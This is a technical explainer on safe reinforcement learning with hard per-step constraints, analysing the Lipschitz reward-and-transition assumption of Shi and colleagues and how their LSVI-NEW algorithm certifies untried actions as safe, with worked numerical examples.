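# Lipschitz rewards and safe transitions in feature space as a condition for learning safe policies

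## Learning a task without taking an unsafe step

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning restricts what the program may do, and in the strictest version the restriction holds at every step, both during and after learning. The program then cannot try an action just to see whether it is dangerous. It has to start from behaviour already known to be safe and extend it to actions that closely resemble it. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) stated a condition under which this kind of learning can still end near the best safe behaviour. Safe choices with similar descriptions must earn similar rewards and lead to similar situations later. They call this the assumption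 of Lipschitz rewards and transitions.

### States, actions and episodes

Reinforcement learning tasks are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each step, the learner is in a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state, drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This move is called a transition, and a state together with the action taken there is called a state-action pair. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action might be the torque its motors apply, and the reward might be its progress towards putting a part in place.

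In the episodic version of the model, the learner has K episodes, or attempts at the task. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, and then the process restarts. A robot arm that makes 50 moves in each of 2,000 attempts has H = 50 and K = 2,000, or 100,000 steps in all. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state at each step, and its value is the expected total reward from a given state to the end of the episode. In Shi and colleagues' setting, the learner knows the reward function in advance but has to learn the transition probabilities.

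Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees eventually try everything. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced these guarantees to an assumption called ergodicity, which means that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. They objected that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that restarting at the end of each episode plays the same role in the theory, because it undoes earlier mistakes. But a restart assumed in the theory does not repair a broken motor, so the model has to include the safety requirement explicitly for tasks where such damage is possible.

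### A limit at every step

Each transition has a safety cost as well as a reward, and the learner does not know this cost beforehand. The designer limits it, most commonly by capping its expected total over an episode or, equivalently, an average. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends this kind of limit for quantities such as total energy consumption, and a limit at every step for avoiding accidents and damage.

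A policy can keep its average within a limit while breaking that limit on individual steps. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives a robot's torque limit as a typical case where this matters, because exceeding it even once can damage the hardware beyond repair. Suppose the limit is 10 newton-metres and the arm makes 100 moves, 99 of them at 5 newton-metres and one at 60. The average is only 5.55, but the one move at 60 ruins the motor. The problem is worse when costs can be negative, because good steps then offset bad ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying) gives the example of a cost that alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 episodes, where anything above 0 is a violation. The costs sum to 0, although half the episodes break the limit.

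An instantaneous hard constraint closes this gap by requiring the safety cost to stay at or below the limit at every step of every episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a weaker form, which limits only the expected cost at each time step. An action that produces 5 newton-metres with probability 0.99 and 60 with probability 0.01 would satisfy this weaker constraint. Shi and colleagues would count it as unsafe, because they rule out an action if any next state with non-zero probability would push the cost over the limit. Their stricter test requires the learner to know in advance which next states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. Because the learner has only noisy measurements of the safety cost, the guarantee that Shi and colleagues prove holds for all steps of all episodes only with probability 1 − p, where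 the user chooses p.

The learner must satisfy the constraint from the first episode. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general, since safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, not just the final one.

When limits apply at every step, a state can be unsafe simply because it leaves the learner no safe action, and the trouble may have begun several steps earlier. This is harder to see when limits apply to averages. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, describe a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 31 metres to stop, so the collision is already certain. They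 call such a state irrecoverable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) formally defines an irrecoverable state as one that is not itself a violation but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one.

Shi and colleagues sketch the same trap in an episode with an unsafe state at the fifth step. One action at the third step satisfies that step's limit but leads to the unsafe state whatever the learner does at the fourth. A learner that checked each step separately would accept this action. The learner therefore has to look ahead and accept an action only if every state it may lead to still has a safe action, applying the same test at each later step until the episode ends. This search is finite because the episode has a fixed number of steps.

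### An example with one number to choose

In a small example task, the learner's first step is to pick a number x between 0 and 1, which can represent the speed of a machine. The safety cost and the reward are both 0.2 + 0.6x, so a higher speed earns more reward but is more dangerous. The cost limit is 0.8, so the best safe choice is x = 1, where the cost equals the limit and the reward is 0.8.

The learner knows the reward function, that x = 0 is safe and has a cost of 0.2, and that the cost is linear in x, but it does not know the slope. If the slope were 1.2 instead of 0.6, every choice above x = 0.5 would break the limit. Each time the learner plays some x, it gets a noisy reading of the cost there. Unless stated otherwise, it keeps the x it picked at the start for all later steps, with the same cost and reward at each step.

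Learners work with a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes a state-action pair or, in the setting of Shi and colleagues, a state-action pair together with its next state. Here the feature vector is (1, x). Including the constant 1 lets us write the safety cost as a weighted sum of the features, 0.2 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. The learner is missing only one of these weights.

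Feature vectors also supply a distance between choices. For x = 0.2 and x = 0.7 the vectors are (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.7), and they lie 0.5 apart. The rewards are 0.32 and 0.62, a difference of 0.30. The reward therefore changed by 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6 per unit of distance. The largest such ratio over all pairs of points is the Lipschitz constant of the function, usually written L, and a function f is L-Lipschitz if

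|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L · (distance between u and v)

for every u and v. Because the reward in the example is a straight line, every two points give the same ratio and L = 0.6. Liaw and Plaut, who assume an L-Lipschitz reward in their own problem, read the inequality as a statement that similar inputs yield similar outcomes. Not every function has such a constant. If the reward jumped from 0.2 to 0.9 at x = 0.5, the points 0.499 and 0.501 would give a ratio of 0.7 / 0.002 = 350, and points closer to the jump would give larger ratios still, without end.

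The choice x = 0 is the seed. In a task with many steps and random transitions, one safe action is not enough to start from, so Shi and colleagues require a seed safe subgraph, which is a set of states, actions and transitions that the learner knows to be safe before learning begins, along with their safety costs. In a graph with states as points and transitions as arrows, each policy can visit only a certain part, and the seed is one such part in which no transition exceeds the cost limit. They argue that this requirement is realistic because the seed can come from an existing strategy or from earlier trials, possibly ones with low rewards. The learner can experiment only within the safety margin, which is the gap between the cost limit and the cost of the seed, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

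What remains is a measure of how well the learner does. Write V⋆ for the value of the best safe policy and V₁, V₂ and so on for the values of the policies the learner uses in episodes 1, 2 and so on, all taken from the starting state. Its regret after K episodes is the total shortfall:

Regret(K) = (V⋆ − V₁) + (V⋆ − V₂) + … + (V⋆ − V_K)

Regret is measured against the best *safe* policy, so it excludes rewards the learner could only have earned by breaking the limit. In the example with one step per episode, a learner that never leaves the seed earns 0.2 per episode where 0.8 was available. Its regret after K episodes is 0.6K, which is 60 after 100 episodes and 6,000 after 10,000. If a learner's regret instead grows as 0.6√K, it is 6 after 100 episodes and 60 after 10,000, so the average loss per episode falls from 0.06 to 0.006. Regret that grows more slowly than K is called sublinear, and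 it is the usual standard for having learned the task.

### Why the learner needs a seed and a link

The learner in the example needs both things it was given, a safe starting point and a rule (the straight line) that relates the cost of one choice to the cost of another.

Without the seed, the learner cannot guarantee that its first episode is safe, because whatever x it picks, some cost function that fits everything it knows gives that x a cost above 0.8. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" unless it begins in a safe location. The same problem appears in control theory, where *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes that no first action is guaranteed to be safe when the learner has no prior knowledge of how the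 system moves. Wei and colleagues do without a seed, so they accept that some violations are unavoidable and designed their algorithm to keep the total small.

A seed alone does not let the learner make progress if the cost need not follow a straight line and can take any value at each x. Suppose the cost is 0.2 + 0.6x in one world, as before, and in another it is 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.9 everywhere else. However many readings the learner takes at x = 0, they look the same in both worlds. To be safe in the second world it must never leave the seed, so it never leaves the seed in the first world either, where its regret is 0.6K. A learner that does move in search of a better reward immediately breaks the limit in the second world. No algorithm can avoid this, because the learner has to take the risky step to get the data that would distinguish the two worlds. Turchetta and colleagues make the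 same point about discontinuous safety functions, and they avoid the problem by assuming that similar states have similar safety values.

The straight line is a link of this sort. Readings at x = 0 still say nothing about the slope, which is multiplied by zero there. But if the learner can safely get as far as x = 0.1 and finds a cost of 0.26, it can work out that the slope is 0.6 and that x = 1 is within the limit. (With noisy readings it needs many of them.)

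Even a Lipschitz assumption can be too weak if new inputs are too far from familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut prove this for a simpler problem, in which the learner sees an input each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a fixed policy. The problem has no separate safety cost, but rewards can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for committing is L-Lipschitz and known to be positive at one familiar input. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at distance T from the familiar one. The reward for committing might be 1 everywhere, or it might be 1 at the familiar input and fall at the full rate L to 1 − LT at distance T. Both possibilities satisfy the Lipschitz assumption. A learner that always abstains loses T in total in the first case, while a learner that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the second. Either way, the expected loss can grow in proportion to T, so no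 algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, reach a related conclusion for a broad class of problems with a constraint that must hold in every round. They also treat an initial safe set as essential. They define a measure of how much earning reward now conflicts with learning about the constraint, and show that if this measure stays large on average, no safe algorithm can drive its average regret to zero. So an initial safe set and some link from it to other actions are necessary, but whether they suffice depends on how far the learner can get from that set by safe moves.

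The learner has to find out which untried pairs are safe. In the example, that depends on the slope of the cost and on how precisely the readings determine that slope. What the learner loses by staying among the pairs it has shown to be safe also depends on the rewards and transitions. If it has shown that every x up to 0.9 is safe, it loses 0.06 per step, because the reward has a Lipschitz constant of 0.6 and later steps leave x unchanged. Knowing the cost would not be enough to calculate this loss. A learner could show that every x up to 0.99 is safe and still do badly if the reward jumped just before x = 1, or if a difference of 0.01 at the first step grew into a large one by the tenth.

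## What the condition says

Shi and colleagues assume two inequalities. The one for rewards rules out sudden jumps in reward among safe choices, and the one for transitions limits how far similar choices can diverge later.

### The two inequalities

Let u and v be any two safe state-action pairs at the same step h, with feature vectors φ(u) and φ(v). At each step the best safe policy uses some pair, the optimal pair, and the seed contains a known safe one, the seed pair. Write r⋆_h for the reward of the optimal pair, and D_h for the distance between the feature vectors of the optimal pair and the seed pair. The assumption is that some constant δ between 0 and 1 satisfies

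|r(u) − r(v)| / r⋆_h ≤ δ · ‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖ / D_h

and, at every later step h′,

‖φ(u′) − φ(v′)‖ / D_h′ ≤ δ · ‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖ / D_h.

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The pairs u′ and v′ are safe descendants of u and v, meaning the learner can reach them at step h′ by safe transitions.

Both inequalities set a limit of δ times the normalised feature distance between u and v, which is their distance as a fraction of the distance between the optimal pair and the seed pair. The reward inequality limits the difference between their rewards, as a fraction of the optimal pair's reward. The transition inequality limits the normalised distance between their descendants at any later step. If two safe pairs are 0.1 apart in normalised distance and δ is 1, their rewards differ by at most 10% of the optimal pair's reward, and their descendants are at most 0.1 apart at every later step.

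### What the normalisers do

Without scaling, δ would depend on the units. If x were a speed and the designer switched from metres per second to kilometres per hour, every distance would grow by a factor of 3.6 and the change in reward per unit of distance would shrink by the same factor, even though the machine had not changed. Dividing by D_h removes this factor, because D_h grows by the same factor. Dividing by r⋆_h removes the dependence on the units of reward.

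The learner cannot compute either normaliser, because both depend on the best safe policy, which it is trying to find. In the example, the optimal choice is x = 1, so D_h = 1 and r⋆_h = 0.8. But if the unknown slope of the safety cost were 1.2, the best safe choice would be x = 0.5, with D_h = 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. The choices 0.2 and 0.3 would then be 0.2 apart in normalised distance instead of 0.1, and their rewards would differ by 12% of the optimal reward instead of 7.5%. The learner can work out before it starts that the reward changes by 0.6 per unit of x, but it cannot calculate δ from that.

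In some tasks a normaliser is 0, which leaves the condition undefined. A robot arm that earns a reward only when the part is in place earns nothing at the earlier steps, even under the best policy, so r⋆_h is 0 there and the reward inequality divides by zero. D_h is also 0 at any step where the seed pair already has the optimal feature vector. Shi and colleagues do not address these cases when they state the assumption. Multiplying out the denominators could avoid the division by zero, but when D_h is 0 the resulting inequality places no limit on other pairs at that step.

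Random transitions cause another difficulty, because the normaliser contains a single optimal pair with a single next state, while a policy in a random environment may be in any of several states at step h. The feature vector also depends on the next state, so a pair with three possible next states has three feature vectors. Shi and colleagues write the features of a pair with a dot in place of the next state, without defining the dot where they state the condition. In another assumption, they collect a pair's vectors into a matrix with one column for each next state. This would define a distance between two pairs that have the same number of next states and an agreed column order, but not between pairs in general. The running example avoids the problem because each choice has one possible next state.

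### Why only safe pairs count

The condition applies only to pairs that are safe, and to their descendants along safe transitions. This is enough to measure regret, since neither the learner nor the best safe policy uses an unsafe pair. The restriction also makes the condition easier to satisfy. Suppose the machine could run at speeds up to x = 1.5, but jams just above x = 1, where the reward drops from 0.8 to 0. Choices above 1 break the cost limit, so the drop does not affect the condition.

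"Safe" here means safe under the true safety cost, not what the learner has shown to be safe. The designer therefore has to assume the condition holds for a set of pairs whose boundary nobody knows in advance.

Shi and colleagues call an action safe if it meets the limit at its own step. An action that leads into a trap later therefore still counts as safe, although no safe subgraph contains it. Since they look for descendants "in the safe subgraphs", the condition is best read as covering only pairs from which the learner can finish the episode safely.

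### How small δ can be

Shi and colleagues do not test their inequalities on the optimal pair and the seed pair, but this is the quickest way to see what values δ can take. The normalised distance between these two pairs is always 1, because D_h divided by itself is 1. If the seed pair earns r⁰_h, the reward inequality becomes

1 − r⁰_h / r⋆_h ≤ δ.

In the example this gives 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, so δ must be at least 0.75. Other choices of x give the same number because the reward is a straight line. For x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, the rewards differ by 0.12, or 15% of the optimum, and the normalised distance is 0.2, so the ratio is again 0.75.

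A small δ therefore requires a good seed. The seed must earn at least 25% of the optimal reward at every step if δ is 0.75, and at least 90% if δ is 0.1. If the seed earns nothing at a step where the optimal pair earns something, δ must be 1. Since Shi and colleagues expect that seeds may come from trials with low rewards, values near 1 should be common.

The transition inequality is stricter. In the example, the learner keeps its x for the rest of the episode, so the optimal pair leads to x = 1 at every later step and the seed pair leads to x = 0. The normalised distance between the pairs is 1 both now and later, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ δ. Since δ can be at most 1, it must equal 1.

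This argument does not depend on the numbers in the example. Whenever the optimal pair leads to a later step's optimal pair and the seed pair leads to that step's seed pair, the left-hand side is D_h′ divided by D_h′, which is 1. The only exception is a task with one step per episode. It has no later steps to compare, so the reward inequality is the whole condition and δ = 0.75 is enough.

### Two versions of the assumption

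The assumption is worded differently in the preprint, where it is Assumption 3, and in the paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where it is Assumption 4. Shi and colleagues allow δ to be any number from 0 to 1 inclusive in the preprint, but require it to be strictly between 0 and 1 in the published paper.

The change excludes δ = 1, the only value that the check above allows. A larger δ only raises the right-hand side, so an inequality that holds with a smaller δ also holds with δ = 1. The preprint's assumption is therefore equivalent to requiring both inequalities with δ = 1, and δ could be left out. The published assumption requires both to hold with some margin. If the optimal and seed pairs each lead to their own counterparts at later steps, no task with more than one step has that margin, and the running example fails the condition as published.

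The closed interval is probably the better version. The proof, which is worded the same in both texts, bounds the learner's normalised distance from the optimum, and this bound tends to 1 − 1/δ as the uncertainty about safety costs disappears. The limit is 0 when δ = 1, as Shi and colleagues intend, but about −0.11 when δ = 0.9, and a distance cannot be negative. Taking δ = 1 also settles what value to give their algorithm, which needs δ as an input even though the learner cannot measure it.

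Two other changes matter less here. The preprint uses the signed difference in reward, and the published text uses the absolute value. These are equivalent because the inequality must hold for any two pairs, and swapping the pairs reverses the sign. The published text also says that the feature vectors of the subgraphs form a convex set, which means the set contains every point on the line between any two of them.

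### Which kinds of stretching cancel

With δ = 1, one might expect the transition inequality to forbid distances from growing. It does not, because the normaliser changes from step to step. Written with ordinary distances, the inequality is

‖φ(u′) − φ(v′)‖ ≤ δ · (D_h′ / D_h) · ‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖.

Under the inequality, the distance between two safe pairs cannot grow by a larger factor than the distance between the optimal pair and the seed pair. For example, two safe pairs may end up twice as far apart from one step to the next if the distance between the optimal pair and the seed pair also doubles.

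Four variants of the example show the difference. In each, the learner picks x at the first step, and the feature vector at the second step is (1, y), where y depends on x. The rewards and safety costs at the second step keep x = 1 as the best safe choice. The raw constant is the Lipschitz constant from the first step to the second, using unnormalised distances.

| y at the second step | Raw constant | Distance between optimal and seed pair at the second step | Smallest δ for the transition inequality |
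|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2x | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x² | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The points x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 are 0.2 apart. When y = x/2, they lead to 0.2 and 0.3. The distance shrinks to 0.1, but D shrinks to 0.5, so the normalised distance is still 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. When y = 2x, they lead to 0.8 and 1.2, and the normalised distance is again 0.4/2 = 0.2. Normalising cancels any stretching or shrinking that affects all distances equally, so δ can be 1 both in a task where differences shrink towards zero and in one where they double at every step.

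Uneven stretching does not cancel. For example, when y = x², the optimal pair and the seed pair stay 1 apart, but the choices 0.9 and 1 lead to 0.81 and 1, so their distance grows from 0.1 to 0.19, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio approaches 2 as the points approach 1. No δ up to 1 is large enough, so this variant fails the condition.

The condition tightly restricts where safe pairs between the seed and the optimum can lead. Take a safe pair whose feature vector is exactly halfway between theirs. Its normalised distance from each is 0.5, so with δ = 1 its descendant can be at most 0.5 from the later seed pair and at most 0.5 from the later optimal pair. Those two are 1 apart, and the only point that close to both is the midpoint. The same argument works for any other fraction, so safe pairs on the line between the seed and the optimum must lead to pairs at the same fraction of the line at every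 later step. Such pairs normally exist because Shi and colleagues also assume star convexity, which makes every point on the line from the seed feature vector to any available one available too. The condition restricts pairs away from the line less, and the distances between them may shrink.

The reward inequality is looser. With δ = 1, it allows the reward in the example to change by up to r⋆_h / D_h = 0.8 per unit of x, while the actual slope is 0.6, so the reward could curve a little without violating the condition. This slack exists only because the seed's reward is positive. If it were zero, the reward would also have to follow a straight line from the seed to the optimum.

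Shi and colleagues write that the assumption is required for sublinear regret. They argue that without it, a learner close to the optimum could still face a large gap in reward, either immediately or at later steps. The variant with y = x² suggests that this argument supports a weaker assumption. If the reward at the second step is 0.2 + 0.6y, a learner that stops at x = 0.99 loses 0.006 at the first step and about 0.012 at the second. The condition fails in this variant, but a learner close to the optimum still loses little reward. Some limit on how fast differences grow is needed, but it does not have to be the rate at which the optimal pair and the seed pair separate.

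### Which descendants the condition compares

So far each pair has had a single descendant at each later step, because the learner keeps its x. In most tasks a pair has many, because chance may lead to several next states and the learner can choose among several actions in each. Shi and colleagues refer to "the descendant" of a pair without explaining which one they mean.

The condition cannot apply to all safe descendants. Suppose the learner picks a new x at every step, so that x = 0.3 now can lead to x = 0 or x = 1 at the next step. Let u and v both be the pair with x = 0.3. The right-hand side of the transition inequality is then 0, but their descendants can be 1 apart. To satisfy the inequality, all safe descendants of a pair at a given step would need the same feature vector. The problem remains if u and v must be different pairs. With x = 0.3 for u and x = 0.3001 for v, every descendant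 of u would have to lie within 0.0001 of every descendant of v.

If the condition applied to all descendants, it would also leave almost nothing to learn after the first action. Every episode starts in the same state, so the first action would determine the feature vector at every later step. The reward inequality would then determine the reward too, so choosing well at the second step would bring no benefit.

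A more useful interpretation requires only that, for each safe descendant of u, some safe descendant of v is close enough to satisfy the inequality. This is easy when the learner picks a new x at every step, because whatever it could do after u it could also do after v, so the two descendants can be identical, at distance 0. A learner that plays the seed at the first step can switch to x = 1 at the second, so the optimal pair and the seed pair no longer require δ = 1. The reward inequality still requires δ = 0.75, which is now enough for both inequalities and agrees with the published wording. In the original example, where the learner has to keep its x, the seed's only descendant is the seed, and δ must still be 1.

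A δ below 1 means that the learner can partly recover from a poor choice. If δ is 0.8 and the learner has taken the seed action, then at the next step there is a safe action at a normalised distance of at most 0.8 from the optimal pair. The condition only guarantees that this action exists, so the learner still has to find it and show that it is safe.

In their proof, Shi and colleagues apply the condition to descendants twice, each time to show that a suitable action exists. In one case, they start from a safe action near the optimum at an earlier step and infer that a safe action near the optimum exists at a later one. In the other, they start from a safe action at a later step and infer that some current action leads into at least one safe subgraph. Neither inference requires every descendant to be close.

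But the proof needs more than "some descendant" guarantees. One of its lemmas asserts that a safe action close to the optimum exists in every state of a set that includes all the states the learner's policy may visit outside the optimal subgraph. The learner chooses its action, but the next state is random. Suppose u always leads to x = 0.2, while v leads to 0.2 with probability 0.01 and to 0.9 with probability 0.99, and the learner cannot change x afterwards. Then v has a matching descendant, at distance 0, but a learner that takes v will nearly always end up 0.7 away from it.

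Requiring every random outcome of v to be close to every random outcome of u, on the other hand, would be too strict. If the optimal pair leads to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, its own outcomes are 0.6 apart. An outcome of 0.79 from a neighbouring pair is close to 0.8 but far from 0.2, and the condition as stated does not specify which comparison counts.

The standard remedy is to match the outcomes by probability. Suppose u leads to 0.2 or 0.8, and v leads to 0.3 or 0.9, each with probability one half. Matching 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.8 with 0.9 gives an average distance of 0.1, while matching 0.2 with 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.3 gives 0.6. The Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the smallest average distance over all matchings, which is 0.1 here. In the case where v leads to 0.9 with probability 0.99, the distance is 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, so it reflects the likely bad outcome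 despite the rare good one. A pair compared with itself has a Wasserstein distance of 0 however random its outcomes are, because each outcome can be matched with itself.

An average like this suits the condition's purpose, since regret concerns expected reward. It would not be suitable for deciding whether an action is safe, because a rare violation barely changes the average. The transition inequality of Shi and colleagues contains no probabilities, so using the Wasserstein distance would mean changing their condition.

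### The usual Lipschitz Markov decision process

The Wasserstein distance is part of the usual definition of a Lipschitz Markov decision process. That definition starts from a distance d(u, v) between state-action pairs and requires two constants, L_r for rewards and L_P for transitions, such that

|r(u) − r(v)| ≤ L_r · d(u, v)

W(P(u), P(v)) ≤ L_P · d(u, v)

for all pairs u and v. Here P(u) is the probability distribution of the next state after u, and W is the Wasserstein distance. The constants can be any finite numbers, and nothing in the definition refers to a best policy or a seed.

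It also avoids the confusion about descendants, because the transition inequality compares only next states, which depend on chance, and leaves the next action to the learner. Shi and colleagues' condition compares later state-action pairs, which depend on both the environment and the learner's choices.

The usual definition covers a single transition, and limits for later steps come from multiplying by L_P once per step. If L_P is 2 and the learner takes the same actions from two different states, the distance between the states can double at every step and be 512 times larger after nine. The condition of Shi and colleagues applies the same δ to every later step, so its limit on normalised distances does not grow this way. However, normalised distances don't show growth that is uniform, because if every distance doubles at each step, D_h also grows by a factor of 512 over nine steps.

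One can convert raw constants into a value of δ if the normalisers are known. For tasks in which each pair has one descendant at each later step, let L_r be the raw constant of the reward at step h, and L_h,h′ the raw constant from step h to step h′, both taken over safe pairs only. The two inequalities then hold if

δ ≥ L_r · D_h / r⋆_h and δ ≥ L_h,h′ · D_h / D_h′.

For the running example, these are 0.6 × 1/0.8 = 0.75 and 1 × 1/1 = 1, as before. For y = x², the second value is 2 × 1/1 = 2, which is too large.

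Neither definition implies the other. The variant with y = x² satisfies the usual definition with L_P = 2 but fails the condition of Shi and colleagues. The machine that jams just above x = 1 satisfies their condition, because the jam affects only unsafe pairs, but not the usual definition, because its reward drops too suddenly for any finite L_r.

A third option is to keep raw constants but apply them only to safe pairs. Both the y = x² variant and the jamming machine would satisfy that condition. It would also be easier to discuss with an engineer, who may know how quickly a motor's position responds to its torque but cannot know how far the seed is from an optimum that nobody has found. However, a finite constant alone does not ensure that staying close keeps the loss small, because a constant of 2 per step allows a very large loss over a long episode.

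## Certifying untried actions from a linear safety cost

The Lipschitz condition limits how much reward a learner loses by staying close to the best safe behaviour. To determine which actions are safe, Shi and colleagues also assume that the safety cost is linear in the features. Before each episode, their algorithm, LSVI-NEW (Least-Square Value Iteration by lookiNg ahEad and peeking backWard), estimates the safety cost of every transition from the readings so far and adds a confidence width to allow for error. An action passes only if this sum is within the limit for every next state it can lead to and each of those states also has an action that passes.

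### Estimating the cost of an untried transition

At step h, a transition with feature vector φ has safety cost γ_h · φ, a weighted sum of its features. The learner knows the features but not the weights γ_h. Because all transitions at a step share the same weights, measuring the cost of some helps the learner predict the cost of others.

Suppose the seed transition has feature vector φ⁰ and known cost c⁰. Because cost is linear in the features, a vector in the same direction but half as long has cost c⁰/2. LSVI-NEW therefore splits every feature vector into a part along φ⁰, whose cost follows from c⁰, and a perpendicular remainder φ⊥. It only has to estimate the weights on the remainder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) used the same split in SLUCB-QVI, an earlier algorithm for tasks in which actions can be unsafe but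 states cannot.

In the running example, the seed vector is (1, 0) and costs 0.2. The vector (1, x) splits into (1, 0), which costs 0.2, and (0, x), which costs the unknown slope times x. Subtracting 0.2 from each reading leaves a noisy measurement of slope times x. LSVI-NEW fits the slope by regularised least squares, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the squared slope:

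estimated slope = Σ xᵢ · (readingᵢ − 0.2) / (λ + Σ xᵢ²)

The sums run over all past readings at that step. The penalty gives an estimate even before there is useful data, but it also pulls the estimate towards 0. If λ = 2, the xᵢ² add up to 8 and the readings contain no noise, the estimate is 0.6 × 8 / 10 = 0.48 instead of the true 0.6. An estimate that is too low makes actions look safer than they are, so the confidence width must cover this error as well as the noise.

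With more features, the slope becomes a list of estimated weights γ̂, and the upper bound on the cost of a transition is

known cost along φ⁰ + γ̂ · φ⊥ + β · √(φ⊥ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ⊥).

The last term is the confidence width. The matrix Λ adds up the remainders of all past transitions, so the width is small in directions where the learner has many readings and large where it has few. Λ is zero along φ⁰, so it can only be inverted within the space of remainders. In the example, the width on the slope is β / √(λ + Σ xᵢ²), and the width on the cost at x is x times that. A reading at x = 0.8 adds 0.64 to the sum, while a reading at x = 0.1 adds 0.01, so one reading at 0.8 narrows the width as much as 64 readings at 0.1.

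The factor β must be at least

σ · √(d · log((2 + 2TM²/λ) / p)) + √λ · B,

where σ measures the noise, d is the number of features, T = HK is the total number of steps, M bounds the length of the feature vectors and B bounds the length of the unknown weight vector. The first part covers noise, and the second covers the pull towards 0.

The learner also needs the bound B to leave the seed. LSVI-NEW starts with a phase of episodes played entirely inside the seed, but in the running example these give no information about the slope. The learner does know in advance that the slope cannot exceed B. If B = 3, every x up to 0.2 is safe, because even the steepest possible line reaches only 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.8 there. LSVI-NEW certifies a slightly smaller range at first, because β also contains the noise term. Amani and colleagues derive a similar formula for β but treat β as a tuning parameter in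 their implementation. A smaller β lets the learner move faster, but the proof of safety no longer applies if β falls below the required value.

### How far the learner can go in the example

Suppose the learner has estimated the slope correctly at 0.6, with a width of 0.2. The highest plausible slope is then 0.8, so the learner certifies x if 0.2 + 0.8x ≤ 0.8, which holds for every x up to 0.75. If the width falls to 0.05, the highest plausible slope is 0.65, and the learner can certify x up to about 0.92. Reducing the width this much takes a lot of data, because λ + Σ xᵢ² has to become 16 times as large.

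The estimate will usually be somewhat wrong, and with a width of 0.2 it can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. If it is 0.8, the highest plausible slope is 1 and the learner certifies only x up to 0.6. If it is 0.4, the highest plausible slope is 0.6 and the learner certifies everything up to x = 1, where the true cost is exactly at the limit. So even the largest underestimate that the width allows keeps the learner within the true boundary.

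This reasoning depends on the cost being linear in x. If the true cost were 0.2 + 0.8x², it would exceed the limit for every x above about 0.87. A learner that took all its readings at x = 0.5 would measure a cost of 0.4 and infer a slope of 0.4. With a width of 0.05, it would certify every x up to 1, where the true cost is 1.0. More readings at x = 0.5 would increase the learner's confidence without correcting the error.

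### Working backward from the last step

The upper bounds cover one step at a time, but an action that is within the limit now can lead into a trap. LSVI-NEW handles this by starting at the last step, H, and working back to the first. At step H there is no further action to take, and it keeps every state whose upper bound is within the limit. At each earlier step, it keeps an action in a state if two conditions hold:

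1. The upper bound on the cost is within the limit for every possible next state.
2. LSVI-NEW has kept every possible next state at the following step.

The method keeps a state if it keeps at least one of that state's actions. The table shows a small task with three steps and a cost limit of 0.8. The cost bound is the highest over all possible next states.

| Step | State and action | Possible next states | Cost bound | Result |
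|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | none | 0.5 | keep |
| 3 | B | none | 0.7 | keep |
| 3 | C | none | 0.9 | drop: over the limit |
| 2 | D, action 1 | A, B | 0.6 | keep |
| 2 | D, action 2 | B, C | 0.3 | drop: may lead to C |
| 2 | E, action 1 | C | 0.2 | drop: leads to C |
| 2 | E, action 2 | A | 0.85 | drop: over the limit |
| 1 | Start, action 1 | D, E | 0.3 | drop: may lead to E |
| 1 | Start, action 2 | D | 0.5 | keep |

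At the start, the first action has a lower cost bound than the second, but it may lead to E, where neither action passes. So the learner has to take the second action.

State C may be safe. If its true cost is 0.75, its bound of 0.9 comes partly from a lack of data. Once the bound drops below 0.8, LSVI-NEW will also keep action 2 in D, action 1 in E, and then action 1 at the start. Uncertainty about the third step can rule out the best action at the first, even if the first step's costs are known exactly. This is one reason Shi and colleagues raise the estimated value of actions when there is uncertainty about later steps. These additions, called exploration bonuses, encourage the learner to try actions with uncertain outcomes.

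The steps in the running example depend on each other in the same way. The learner keeps the same x throughout an episode, but LSVI-NEW estimates the slope separately at each step. If the estimates at three steps are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.65, each with a width of 0.05, then x can be at most about 0.92, 0.95 and 0.86 when each step is considered alone. The backward construction keeps only choices of x up to 0.86.

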